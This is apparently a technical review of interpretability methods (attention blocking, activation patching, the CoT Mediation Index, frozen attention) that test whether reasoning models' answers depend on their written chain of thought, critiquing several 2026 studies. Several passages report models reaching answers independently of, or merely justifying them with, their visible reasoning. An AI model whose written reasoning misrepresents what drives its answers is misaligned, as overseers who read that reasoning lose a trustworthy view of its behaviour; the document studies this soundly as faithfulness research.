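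A more serious concern is that both methods probably measure larger effects between neighbouring sentences, which could produce a positive correlation even if neither method identified the logical connections. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) tested suppression scores against annotated links between steps, using another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on competition mathematics. The scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest steps. The annotations describe how the text reads, and some of the mismatch could arise because the model may not use its steps the way the text suggests. Still, comparing only sentence pairs the same distance apart would be a better validation.

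The correlations show that suppression scores contain some signal, but they are too weak to support any single link in a trace. They also cover only the effect of one piece of reasoning on another, so a researcher who wants to know what the answer depends on needs separate evidence that the method works for effects on the answer.

### Blocking the answer from a written chain of thought

Published experiments that stop an answer from attending to the written reasoning seem to be rare. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) describe the most direct one in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They calculate the KL divergence between a model's normal answer distribution and its distribution when the answer can attend to the prompt but not the reasoning. A large divergence is supposed to mean that the reasoning was necessary.

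To test blocking as a measure of faithfulness, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model graduate-level science questions with hints, and kept only the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for the DeepSeek model. Jia and colleagues expected blocking attention to the reasoning to change the more faithful model's answers more, but it changed Qwen3-8B's answers less. They conclude that the measure is biased and unreliable on its own. A gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes at the reasoning tokens, ranked the two models as expected.

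The block may have measured dependence well despite the unexpected ranking. The hint was in the prompt, so a model could follow it without any reasoning. A model might write that it is relying on the hint, yet give the same answer when it can't attend to that statement. The judges assessed what the model disclosed in its reasoning, which is closer to faithfulness than to dependence.

Jia and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the answer can attend to the reasoning but not the prompt. *CASE* (2026) shows that, with a similar block, the answer can depend on the prompt only through the activations at the reasoning positions and earlier answer tokens. Those activations may include a guess the model computed from the question before it wrote any useful steps, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove the written steps were enough.

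For a model trained to repair code, the reverse test's score depended heavily on how certain the model was. KL divergence can exaggerate differences between near-certain predictions. If the block reduces an answer's probability from nearly 1 to one in a thousand, the divergence is about 6.9. If it reduces the probability to one in a million, the divergence is about 13.8, although the answer has become very unlikely in both cases. Reporting the answer's probability before and after the block avoids this problem.

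*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) blocked attention around filler tokens while testing Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, with ten worked examples in the prompt. The filler still improved accuracy when it could not attend to any of the preceding text. Across its tasks, the study found no single route that accounted for the benefit. The effect of blocking one route is therefore hard to interpret for filler, and possibly for written reasoning as well.

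### Controls for an unfamiliar state

When accuracy drops after the reasoning is blocked, the model may have lost information it needed, or the block may have put the model into a state that rarely or never occurred in training. Suppose a head gives 0.98 of its attention to the reasoning, 0.015 to a line break and 0.005 to the question. With the reasoning blocked, the line break gets 0.75 and the question 0.25. Both weights are now 50 times larger, and most of the head's output comes from the line break. Later layers may handle this badly even if the question contains everything the model needs. Bogdan and colleagues list such unfamiliar input as a limitation of their experiment.

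The risk that a block itself disrupts the model depends on which attention it removes. If every position after the reasoning loses access to all of it, the model's state is the same as if the reasoning had been deleted, leaving a gap in the position numbers. This is unusual for a reasoning model, but not very strange. Blocking attention in only some layers or heads can produce a combination of activations that no text would produce. In both cases, deleting the reasoning is a useful comparison. If the model answers 30 with the reasoning deleted but fails when a few heads are blocked from attending to it, the block itself probably caused the failure.

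Blocking attention sinks is another source of damage. In a model with many secondary sinks, such as R1-Qwen-7B, blocking the reasoning also blocks these sinks, and the attention they collected shifts to other tokens. The researcher can repeat the experiment with the sinks left visible to see how much of the effect disappears.

A researcher can block an equal number of question tokens to test whether the reasoning matters more than other text. But the question contains the numbers 5 and 12, so this is not a neutral control. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025), blocking the question during generation made a model skip explicit thinking in some cases. Blocking the question is more useful as an example of a large effect.

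A more neutral control is to insert an irrelevant passage of the same length into the reasoning and block that instead. If blocking a paragraph about train timetables changes the perimeter, the intervention is too disruptive. But irrelevant text often receives little attention, so blocking it may disturb the model much less than blocking the original reasoning. Blocking 30 tokens with a combined weight of 0.25 increases every other weight in the row by a third, while a combined weight of 0.001 gives an increase of only 0.1%. The control passage should therefore match the original in the attention it receives as well as in length. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also compares its main block with blocks on other kinds of connection in the same layers, which shows whether those layers are easy to disrupt in general.

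Researchers also need to check that the output is still fluent. *EpiKV* (2026) studied methods that save memory by discarding earlier tokens while a model reasons, so that later tokens can't attend to them. The additional errors came from outputs that looped until they reached the length limit and never gave an answer. Judged by accuracy alone, such a breakdown would look like evidence that the model needed the missing text. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), blocking the final position from attending to the question changed the model's answer, but the model still gave one. A coherent change, such as from "30 cm" to "32 cm", is much better evidence of dependence on the blocked text than a page of repeated words, so researchers should separately count unchanged answers, different but coherent answers, and failures to answer.

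## Replacing activations at the reasoning tokens

Blocking attention can show that a path from the reasoning to the answer matters, but not what information it carries. Activation patching leaves the path open and replaces the activations at chosen reasoning tokens with those from a second run, in which the reasoning reaches a different result. If the answer shifts towards that result, the inserted activations carried information about it.

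### Two runs and a patch

For the triangle problem, the researcher needs two transcripts that differ only in the last step of the derivation. The clean one ends with "= 30 cm" and the corrupted one with "= 32 cm". The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the clean transcript and save its activations.
2. Run the corrupted transcript and record the logits of "30" and "32" where the answer gives the perimeter.
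3. Run the corrupted transcript again, overwriting the activations at one position and layer with the saved ones.
4. Repeat the third step for other positions and layers.

The normalised logit difference expresses the effect as a fraction of the gap between the two original runs:

$$
\text{NLD}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}
$$

Here *LD* is the logit of "30" minus the logit of "32". If it is 2.2 in the clean run, −1.8 in the corrupted run and 1.2 after the patch, the NLD is 3.0/4.0 = 0.75. An NLD of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it transferred the whole difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can detect components that work against the correct answer.

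The choice of transcripts determines what the patch tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian translation shows where the model stores the language of the prompt, and patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Anything the two transcripts share has little influence on the result. If a head attends to line breaks in the reasoning only to lay out the answer, blocking it may change the output, but replacing the activations at one line break with those from a nearly identical one will not.

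The layer matters because information moves between positions as the network runs. Patching the "32" before the first layer is the same as typing "30" in its place. Patching it at layer 20 doesn't change information that has already moved to other positions, so the patch comes too late if the number reached the answer position in layer 15. The effect of patching a reasoning token therefore tends to fall with depth, while the effect of patching the answer position rises. Patching the last position after the last layer always gives an NLD of 1, because the vector there alone determines the prediction.

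Patching can go in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for copying clean activations into the corrupted run, which tests whether they are enough to restore the clean answer. "Noising" copies corrupted activations into the clean run, which tests whether the clean ones are necessary. Suppose the derivation states the perimeter twice and the model can read the answer from either statement. Noising one statement doesn't change the answer, since the other still gives 30, but denoising one may restore the 30. If the model instead has to add two subtotals, noising either one changes the answer, while denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still wrong.

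*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. The subtotals are a counterexample, because each contains information needed for the answer.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Zhang and colleagues applied patching to the three distilled models whose attention they had measured. In their task, a model chooses between two options, as in "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" The corrupted version replaces "pentagon" with "hexagon". OpenAI's o1 wrote 200 such pairs on a range of subjects, and 103 of them had options that were single tokens in all three models. After discarding responses longer than 3,000 tokens, the researchers had 67 pairs for R1-Qwen-7B and 59 for R1-Llama-8B, but only 22 for R1-Qwen-1.5B, which wrote longer reasoning.

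Patching needs matching positions, but a model writes different reasoning for each question. Zhang and colleagues therefore ended the reasoning in both runs with the same kind of closing phrase, and gave the answers a common lead-in that stops just before the result. They then added padding tokens to the start of the shorter reasoning and answer segments to equalise the lengths. Since these changes can alter the model's preferred answer, they discarded pairs whose absolute logit difference was above 5 after alignment. As they describe it, this rule removes cases where the model is very confident, but does not ensure that it still prefers the right option.

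They patched the residual stream at each token of the closing phrase and at the last few tokens of the answer's lead-in, layer by layer. In the polygon example, patching the number the reasoning concludes with raised the NLD to at most about 0.5. This effect faded in the middle layers. At around the same depth, patching the last tokens before the prediction began to have an effect. Attention probably moves the number from the reasoning to the answer in these layers.

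The effect shifted to the final position in the other pairs too, in roughly the layers where Zhang and colleagues had found their reasoning-focus heads. Patching the final position must eventually give an NLD of 1, so only the depth at which its effect starts to rise is informative. The agreement with the attention results is encouraging, but the researchers patched whole residual-stream vectors, so they can't say which heads carried the number.

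The effect was stronger when the reasoning's closing phrase contained the formatting command that puts a box around the final result. The answer's lead-in ends with the same command. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the repetition activates induction heads, which would find the earlier command and copy what followed it. If so, part of the measured effect depends on formatting that the researchers added.

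The paper is inconsistent about the direction of patching. In its description of the settings, activations from the corrupted run replace those in the clean run, but in the introduction to the experiment, the results and the formula for the NLD, clean activations replace corrupted ones. The second version is more likely to be right, because with that formula a patch into the clean run that had no effect would score 1 instead of 0. The inconsistency matters less here than in many experiments, because the pentagon and hexagon questions are equally sensible and "corrupted" is only a label for one of them.

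### Does 0.5 mean the answer flipped?

Zhang and colleagues explain that an NLD approaching 1 indicates a flipped answer, but then call a patch that reaches about 0.5 "highly effective in flipping the answer". Whether 0.5 is enough depends on how confident the model was in each of the original runs. The patched run prefers the clean answer once its logit difference rises above 0, which happens when

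$$
\text{NLD}>\frac{-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}
$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, the threshold is 0.33. An NLD of 0.5 then gives a logit difference of 1, and the answer flips. If the differences are 2 and −4, the threshold is 0.67. An NLD of 0.5 then gives a logit difference of −1, so the model still gives the original answer. If the two runs are equally confident, an NLD of 0.5 gives a logit difference of 0, so the two answers tie.

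A patch that simply erased the model's preference would also produce a tie. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can give this kind of false positive. The corrupted run strongly favours one option at first, so any damage that makes the model less certain will move the difference towards the other. The researcher can check whether the logit of "5" rises or the logit of "6" merely falls. The researcher can also patch in a "7" from a transcript about heptagons. If the "7" moves the difference between "5" and "6" just as far, the original patch may have removed a number without transferring a new one.

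*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the fractional change in the logit difference and the share of predictions that flipped. It presents the fractional change as the better measure of a patch's success, but a claim about flipped answers requires the share of predictions that flipped.

A real transfer of 0.5 from a single token would still be substantial, because other text in the patched run favors the original number. The question still asks about a hexagon, the earlier reasoning still discusses one, and the answer's lead-in names the condition again just before the result. This finding is good evidence that these models' answers draw on the conclusion written in the reasoning, at least when the conclusion is in a standard format.

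The experiment is much weaker evidence that the models need the reasoning. Even a small model could probably say how many sides a hexagon or a triangle has without any working. Because Zhang and colleagues patched only the closing phrase, the experiment also doesn't test whether the earlier steps affect the answer.

### Patching reasoning into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched activations from a run with reasoning into a run without it. They had two models solve GSM8K problems step by step, and separately prompted them for only the answer. They then copied the residual-stream vector at one reasoning token to the last position of the answer-only prompt, in the same layer, and let the model continue.

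Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without it. At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of those the model had got wrong with reasoning. But the researchers patched 17 layers at each token, so a 100-token trace allows about 1,700 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

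The success rate of individual patches is more informative. It averaged about 20% in the early layers and 30% or more in the middle and late ones, well above 8.7%. To test whether any disturbance would work as well, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the vectors behind the successful patches with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% of those patches still worked.

They conclude that single reasoning tokens carry enough information to solve the problem. Many patches may instead just prompt the model to start reasoning again. The model could write freely after the patch, and patches from verbs and names often led it to write out a correct solution. In Llama, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for numbers used as inputs to a calculation. Success was also highest for patches from the first quarter of the trace (33.6%) and lowest for the last (22.0%),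 although the model has worked out most of the solution by then. Making the model give a number immediately after the patch would help distinguish the two explanations.

Patching from an unrelated problem is another way to separate the habit of reasoning from the solution, since it can transfer only the habit. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) included this control in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, a study of Qwen2.5-0.5B on simple word problems. They copied the outputs of attention heads at the reasoning tokens into the position after "The answer is" in a run without reasoning. Patching from a different problem had a weaker effect than patching from the same one, but it still moved the model towards its behaviour with reasoning, while random activations did not. This implies that some of what a patch transfers is common to many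 problems.

Dura and colleagues also found that replacing the output of one head at a time made no meaningful difference. They had to replace many heads together to get an effect. A null result from a single head is therefore weak evidence that the answer doesn't draw on the reasoning.

### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, turned patching into a score called the CoT Mediation Index (CMI). They run a question with and without a chain of thought. In one layer, they overwrite the activations at the reasoning positions with activations from the run without reasoning, and measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. This is the CoT drop, $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$. They then do the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning and average over several draws, which gives the control drop, $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$.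 If a patch makes the answer more likely, its drop counts as zero. The index for that layer is

$$
\text{CMI}=\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}}-\Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\max(\Delta_{\text{cot}}+\Delta_{\text{ctrl}},\ 0.001)}
$$

If the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, the CMI is 0. The bypass score is 1 − CMI, so a high score is supposed to mean that the model reaches its answer without using the written reasoning.

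Suppose that patching the reasoning lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.9 and the control patch lowers it by 0.3. The CMI is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. Drops of 0.0009 and 0.0003 give the same CMI, but each reduces the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, whereas the larger drops reduce it by 59% and 26%. The index therefore measures how specific the effect is to the reasoning positions and gives almost no information about its size. Anyone who uses it should also report the drops.

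The main results come from 20 questions in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. For each model, the table gives the average CMI over all layers and questions, the number of layers the paper lists, and the layers in which the average was above zero.

| Model | Mean CMI | Layers listed | Layers with CMI above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 32 | 0–31 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 32 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12, 14–16, 21–31 |
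| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 28 | 0–8, 26, 27 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 36 | 2–6, 8–14, 25–29, 33–35 |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 36 | 0–2 |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 32 | 29–31 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 32 | 29–31 |
| phi-1_5 | 0.0092 | 24 | 21, 22 |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 40 | 3–5, 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 36 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 36 | – |

Phi-4-mini-reasoning scores far higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, and Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning explains the difference. They also suggest that the first model in the table has positive scores in every layer because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Both explanations are plausible, but they are based on very few models, which also differ in other ways.

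Some of the averages depend on only a few scores. Qwen3-8B has 36 × 20 = 720 scores, and the paper reports that 0.14% of them, or one score, were above zero. Their mean is 0.0014, so that score must have been close to 1. The index therefore indicates nearly complete mediation in one layer on one question and none anywhere else. This looks more like an accident of measurement than a property of the model.

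The table probably also contains errors. The entries for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, including the percentage of positive scores (2.66%), so one row may be a copy of the other. The layer counts need checking against the models' published configurations, especially those for Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Qwen3-0.6B is listed with four more layers than the larger Qwen3-1.7B, which would be odd, and if it has 28 layers like Qwen3-1.7B, layers 29 to 31 do not exist. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues use Qwen3-0.6B's late peak and DialoGPT-large's early one to argue that the depth at which a model uses its reasoning depends on its architecture, but that comparison should wait until the Qwen3-0.6B row has been checked.

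### A weak control and puzzling late layers

The control patch is meant to measure how sensitive the model is to patching in general. But most of the text outside the reasoning is the question, which comes first in both runs. Tokens can't attend to later text, so the activations at the question tokens are the same with and without the reasoning, and copying them between runs changes nothing. A control that falls mostly on the question will therefore have a drop near zero, and the CMI will be close to 1 whenever the CoT drop reaches 0.001, however small the effect on the answer.

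The main patch has a related problem. It copies activations between positions with the same number, but the run without reasoning is shorter. The first words of the reasoning therefore line up with "Final answer:" in the shorter run, and later words line up with no text. The paper does not explain what the patch inserts at those later positions. A better control would replace the reasoning with an equally long passage that reaches the same answer in different words, because the patch would then disturb the same positions without changing the result.

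Low scores are also hard to interpret, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn. If the model reads the reasoning in early layers and stores what it needs at other positions, patching the reasoning positions in later layers has no effect, even if the answer depends completely on the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues observed the same transfer of information in the middle layers. A CMI of zero in late layers therefore shows only that the answer no longer needs anything from the reasoning positions. Concluding that a model bypasses its reasoning requires checking the scores from the earliest layers.

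Several of the positive scores are puzzling for the same reason. According to the paper, the patch replaces the output of each layer. If the layers are numbered from 0, layer 31 is the last of 32, and no later attention could carry a change from a reasoning position to the answer. A positive score there suggests either that the numbering is off by one or that the patched positions include those used to predict the answer. The patch could include those positions when the software fails to find the reasoning in the prompt, because it then patches the last few tokens instead. Some of the "reasoning windows" in the late layers may therefore be unrelated to whether the model reads its reasoning.

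### What counts as reasoning in these tests

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues took ten questions from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions, and tested each with a true and a false answer. The CMI was exactly 0 in 17 of the 20 cases and at most 0.0092 in the others, which they describe as near-total bypass. But the prompts contain only the question, the sentence "Let's think step by step." and the answer, with no reasoning. The scores therefore show only that a stock phrase had little effect on the answer, as one would expect, not that a model ignored its reasoning.

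The StrategyQA prompts include a list of facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset, and the grade-school problems come with worked solutions from the data file. The index therefore tests whether a model uses text it was given. A model might treat its own reasoning differently, since it could have settled on an answer before writing any.

The grade-school test covers 20 problems and one model, DialoGPT-large. The CMI ranges from 0 on five problems to 0.868. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the reasoning when it gives the correct answer a low probability, but the correlation between the CMI and the improbability of the answer is only about 0.13 across the 20 problems. The problem with the highest CMI fits their suggestion, while one of the problems with a CMI of 0 has an even less probable answer.

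### Patching individual features

A residual-stream vector mixes many kinds of information, so patching all of it can't show which kind mattered. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, stands for something recognisable. A researcher can swap the values of a few features, convert the result back into a residual-stream vector and let the model continue.

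In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein patched features from a chain-of-thought run into a plain run and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. They tested Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on GSM8K problems. In Pythia-2.8B, the patches consistently made the correct answer more likely, and in one setting swapping just two features raised its log-probability by more than 3.2. In Pythia-70M, the patches had unreliable effects and often made the correct answer less likely.

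Patching random features in the larger model often worked better than patching those that differed most between the runs. The researchers conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. The result could also come from mismatched features. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, and features with the same number in the two dictionaries need not match. If they encoded each run with its own autoencoder, swapping features by number would have mixed unrelated ones. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes another hazard of patching only part of a vector, an illusion in which the output changes for reasons unrelated to the intended feature.

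The experiment has little bearing on whether a model reads its own chain of thought. "Chain of thought" here means three worked examples placed before the question. The researchers patched only the last token of the prompt, in layer 2, before the model had written any reasoning of its own.

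## Checking whether the test changes what the model reads

Every test that alters the reasoning assumes that the model uses the altered version as it used the original. Suppose a researcher changes the end of the triangle derivation to "= 32 cm". A model that would otherwise have copied the last number might now add 5, 12 and 13 again and answer 30. The test would show no dependence on the last step, even though the model relied on it in the original run. *Schrödinger’s CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of an error like this. The manuscript was submitted to the COLM 2026 conference and also served as Kang's master's report, so it may not have passed peer review.

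### Altering one number in a sum

Kang and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model with public weights, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. They chose this task because the model may be able to do it without written steps. The model's own traces varied in format, so the researchers made 256 traces from a template that differ only in their numbers. For 123 + 456, the template splits 456 into 400, 50 and 6, then gives 123 + 400 = 523, 523 + 50 = 573 and 573 + 6 = 579. It then states the sum and repeats it in a reminder of what to output.

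In the first experiment, the researchers altered one number and checked the next result. If "523 + 50 =" becomes "423 + 50 =", a model that uses the written number should continue with 473. The next result reflected the altered number 39.3% of the time on average across five steps (the three additions and the two restatements of the sum), and 21.1% of the time for the second addition. Even when the model only had to copy the total into "So the sum is", it copied the altered total about half the time and gave the original one otherwise.

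The results do not establish Kang and colleagues' conclusion that, at least half the time, the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain of thought. "573 + 6" was still in the trace, unaltered, just before the altered total, so the model could have added those numbers again and got 579 from the written reasoning. The percentages also count only the most likely output. In many traces the original and altered results both had substantial probability, so a step can affect the probabilities for the next number without determining which number is most likely.

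The partial sum 523 appears twice in the template, once as the result of the first addition and once as the start of the second. Kang and colleagues also altered each copy alone and both together.

| Numbers altered before the second addition | Altered value carries through |
|---|---|
| First copy of the partial sum | 9.4% |
| Second copy | 21.1% |
| Second copy and the "123 + 400" before it | 52.7% |
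| Second copy and both appearances of "123 + 400" | 58.8% |
| Both copies of the partial sum | 100.0% |

When both copies were altered, the trace contained the false statement "123 + 400 = 423", but the model always continued with 473. A wrong calculation alone therefore does not make the model abandon a written number. The deciding factor seems to be whether the two copies agree.

The same happened with the tokens of the model's answer to the user, whereas the other results are about later reasoning. The model always gave the original answer when the researchers altered only the final restatement of the sum, but it gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time when they altered both restatements. A researcher who ran only the first test would have concluded that the answer didn't depend on the reasoning.

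### What the model writes after an error

In the second experiment, the model continued freely after an alteration at one of 12 positions in each trace, producing 3,072 continuations. Two people labelled 60 of these, drawn from only five addition problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set. The researchers had adjusted its instructions until it agreed with the human labels in 57 of the 60 cases, so its agreement on new cases could be lower.

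| Continuation | What the model does | Human labels | Claude labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow through | Carries the error to a wrong final answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | Adds an unnecessary step that leads back to the correct answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Reasons with the error, then states the correct answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

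In one strange case of recovery, the researchers changed a 100 to a 500 in a breakdown, and the model subtracted 325 to get back to the right total. It must have had information about that total from outside the altered step. Kang and colleagues count recovery and override as justifications of an answer the model already had. Together, they make up a little over a fifth of the continuations under either set of labels.

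Explicit corrections are harder to interpret, because the model may have recalculated the altered step and found it wrong, or it may have already computed the final sum and found that the step didn't lead there. Either way, the model is no longer doing what it did in the untouched run. In behavioural tests that count unchanged final answers, such a correction would count as evidence that the model ignored its reasoning.

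### Patching after the early layers

The third experiment tested where in the network the model responds to the alteration. Kang and colleagues used activation patching on the second addition, replacing the altered number's activations one layer at a time with those from a run on a different problem, in which the altered number was correct. Patching in layers 5 to 19 usually made the model produce the altered result, while patching earlier or later usually left the original result unchanged.

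The failure in late layers is expected, because the number has already moved to the position that predicts the next result. To explain the failure in early layers, Kang and colleagues suggest that the first few layers detect the inconsistency and mark the altered number as unreliable. A patch from layer 5 onwards would replace the marked activations with unmarked ones.

They checked this by patching every layer up to a chosen one, and the pattern was very similar. A later patch therefore doesn't depend on untouched early layers to work. The important change seems to happen at the altered number's position.

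But the change may not be a mark of unreliability. In the early layers, the second copy of the partial sum can attend to the first copy and pick up the original 523. The vector at the second copy would then contain both numbers, and a patch at layer 5 would remove the original. This explanation fits both versions of the experiment and doesn't require the model to detect errors.

Another test of the proposed mark was also inconclusive. The researchers took a steering vector that makes models backtrack more often, treated it as a direction for "doubt", and subtracted it at layer 12. The altered value then carried through 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%. Random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. However, the doubt vector's direction was almost unrelated to the average difference between altered and clean activations. Subtracting it may have made the model less likely to correct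 errors, whatever had prompted the correction.

### Freezing the attention pattern

The fourth experiment is the strongest evidence that altering a number changes what the model reads. An attention pattern is the full set of attention weights from a run. To freeze it, a researcher does the following:

1. Run a donor transcript and save the attention weights of every head.
2. Run the altered transcript, but replace the weights in each head with the saved ones after the softmax.
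3. Let the model compute the value vectors from the altered transcript as usual, and record the next result.

The output of a head at position *i* is then

$$
\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{\text{donor}}\,v_j^{\text{altered}}
$$

The queries and keys no longer have any effect. The head draws on the same positions in the same proportions as in the donor run, but receives the information those positions now hold. The standard template is useful here because the positions in the two transcripts have to match.

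For example, suppose that at "423 + 50 =" a head normally gives 0.60 of its attention to the second copy of the partial sum and 0.10 to the first, but after the alteration it gives them 0.20 and 0.50. With full attention, either copy would raise the logit of the matching result by 3. Under the normal pattern, the head adds 1.8 to the logit of 473 and 0.3 to that of 573, which favours the altered result. Under the shifted pattern, it adds 0.6 and 1.5, which favours the original.

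Kang and colleagues took their donor patterns from 20 other addition problems, each run once without an alteration and once with one. They applied every pattern to all 256 altered traces, which gave 5,120 runs for each kind of donor. For the second addition, the results were:

| Attention in the altered run | Altered value carries through |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Frozen to patterns from clean runs | 73.3% |
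| Frozen to patterns from altered runs | 14.7% |

The third condition is needed because freezing is a large disturbance in itself. The saved weights come from a different problem and may not suit the current one. If that mismatch alone made the model follow the altered number, patterns from altered runs should have had the same effect as patterns from clean ones. Instead, the patterns from altered runs slightly lowered the rate. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) raises the general concern that a transplanted component's effect may not depend on the information it carries.

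Taking donors from other problems gives both frozen conditions a similar mismatch. Using each trace's own clean run as the donor would leave no comparable control, because freezing an altered run to its own attention pattern changes nothing. The third condition would then repeat the first.

The control worked less well at the other steps. Clean patterns generally raised the rate there too, but when the model had to copy the total into "So the sum is", both kinds of frozen pattern gave a lower rate than free attention. At the first addition, patterns from altered runs disrupted the model so badly that it often produced seemingly random numbers close to the original or altered result. Kang and colleagues suspect that freezing damages several mechanisms at once, and that the model still gives the original answer because more of those mechanisms support it.

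### Does the frozen run show normal behaviour?

Kang and colleagues argue that the model normally relies on the written number and shifts its attention elsewhere when the number looks wrong. A simpler explanation is that the model always combines several sources. Suppose that each copy of the partial sum adds 1.5 to the logit of the result it supports, and the original question adds 1.0 to the logit of 573. With one copy altered, 573 gets 2.5 and 473, the result the altered copy supports, gets 1.5. With both altered, 473 gets 3.0 and 573 gets 1.0. The model would then follow the altered number only when both copies were altered, even if its attention never changed.

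Other work makes this redundancy plausible. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried four kinds of intervention on single reasoning steps and found that their outcomes were highly correlated. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since a model can recover the answer from the remaining steps. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models whose internal record of a calculation stays correct even when written steps are noisy or missing. Neither result requires the model to detect tampering with its reasoning.

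Redundancy alone can't explain the freezing experiment, though. If the attention pattern were the same in clean and altered runs, it wouldn't matter which run the pattern came from, but the results differ far too much for that to be true (73.3% versus 14.7%). Altering the number must change the attention pattern in a way that affects the result.

It is less clear that the 73.3% describes the untouched model. In an untouched run, both copies of the partial sum are 523. The head in the earlier example gives them a combined weight of 0.70 and adds 2.1 to the logit of 573. It would add the same amount if the two weights were swapped, so its preference for the second copy makes no difference until someone alters that copy. Freezing the pattern then stops the head from shifting its attention in response to the mismatch, which may create a dependence on the second copy that the model would not otherwise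 show.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the model's normal mechanism. A head might attend to whichever copy agrees with the surrounding text. It would then follow the same rule in clean and altered runs, even though its attention weights would differ. Freezing those weights would disable part of the normal mechanism. Kang and colleagues would be right that the weights change, but their frozen runs would overstate how much the model normally relies on one number.

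A researcher could get closer to an answer by measuring each copy's direct contribution to the logit of 573 in the untouched run. The result would support Kang and colleagues' account if nearly all of the logit came from the second copy, and would favour redundancy if the question or the first copy contributed as much. Indirect routes through later layers would complicate this comparison, but it wouldn't require altering the trace. Until someone makes this measurement, neither 21.1% nor 73.3% is a reliable estimate of how often the untouched run depends on the second copy.

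The evidence is also narrow. The researchers tested frozen attention only on GPT-OSS-20B, with one prompt and one template. They repeated the first experiment on R1-Llama-8B, where altered values carried through much more often, but did not report freezing its attention. Short sums are easy to redo from the question, so a model has many ways to recover from an altered number. It may have fewer in a long derivation, although Kang and colleagues point out that each step could still be easy.

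### Self-repair and dormant pathways

Earlier research found that a network can compensate for damage to its components, which makes a test underestimate their importance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its outputs from other prompts. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made layer 20 contribute more to the original answer. Late feedforward layers that normally lowered that answer's logit also lowered it less. Suppose the replaced layer had contributed 2.0 to the logit, the later attention layer now adds another 0.9, and the feedforward layers subtract 0.6 less. The logit falls by only 0.5, so the test misses three quarters of the layer's original contribution. McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair, and credit Kevin Wang and colleagues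 (2022) with finding the same behaviour earlier in individual attention heads, known as backup heads. The model learned to compensate even though its training never randomly disabled components. Kang and colleagues see their result as extending this work, because a single altered number can cause the shift while every component remains intact.

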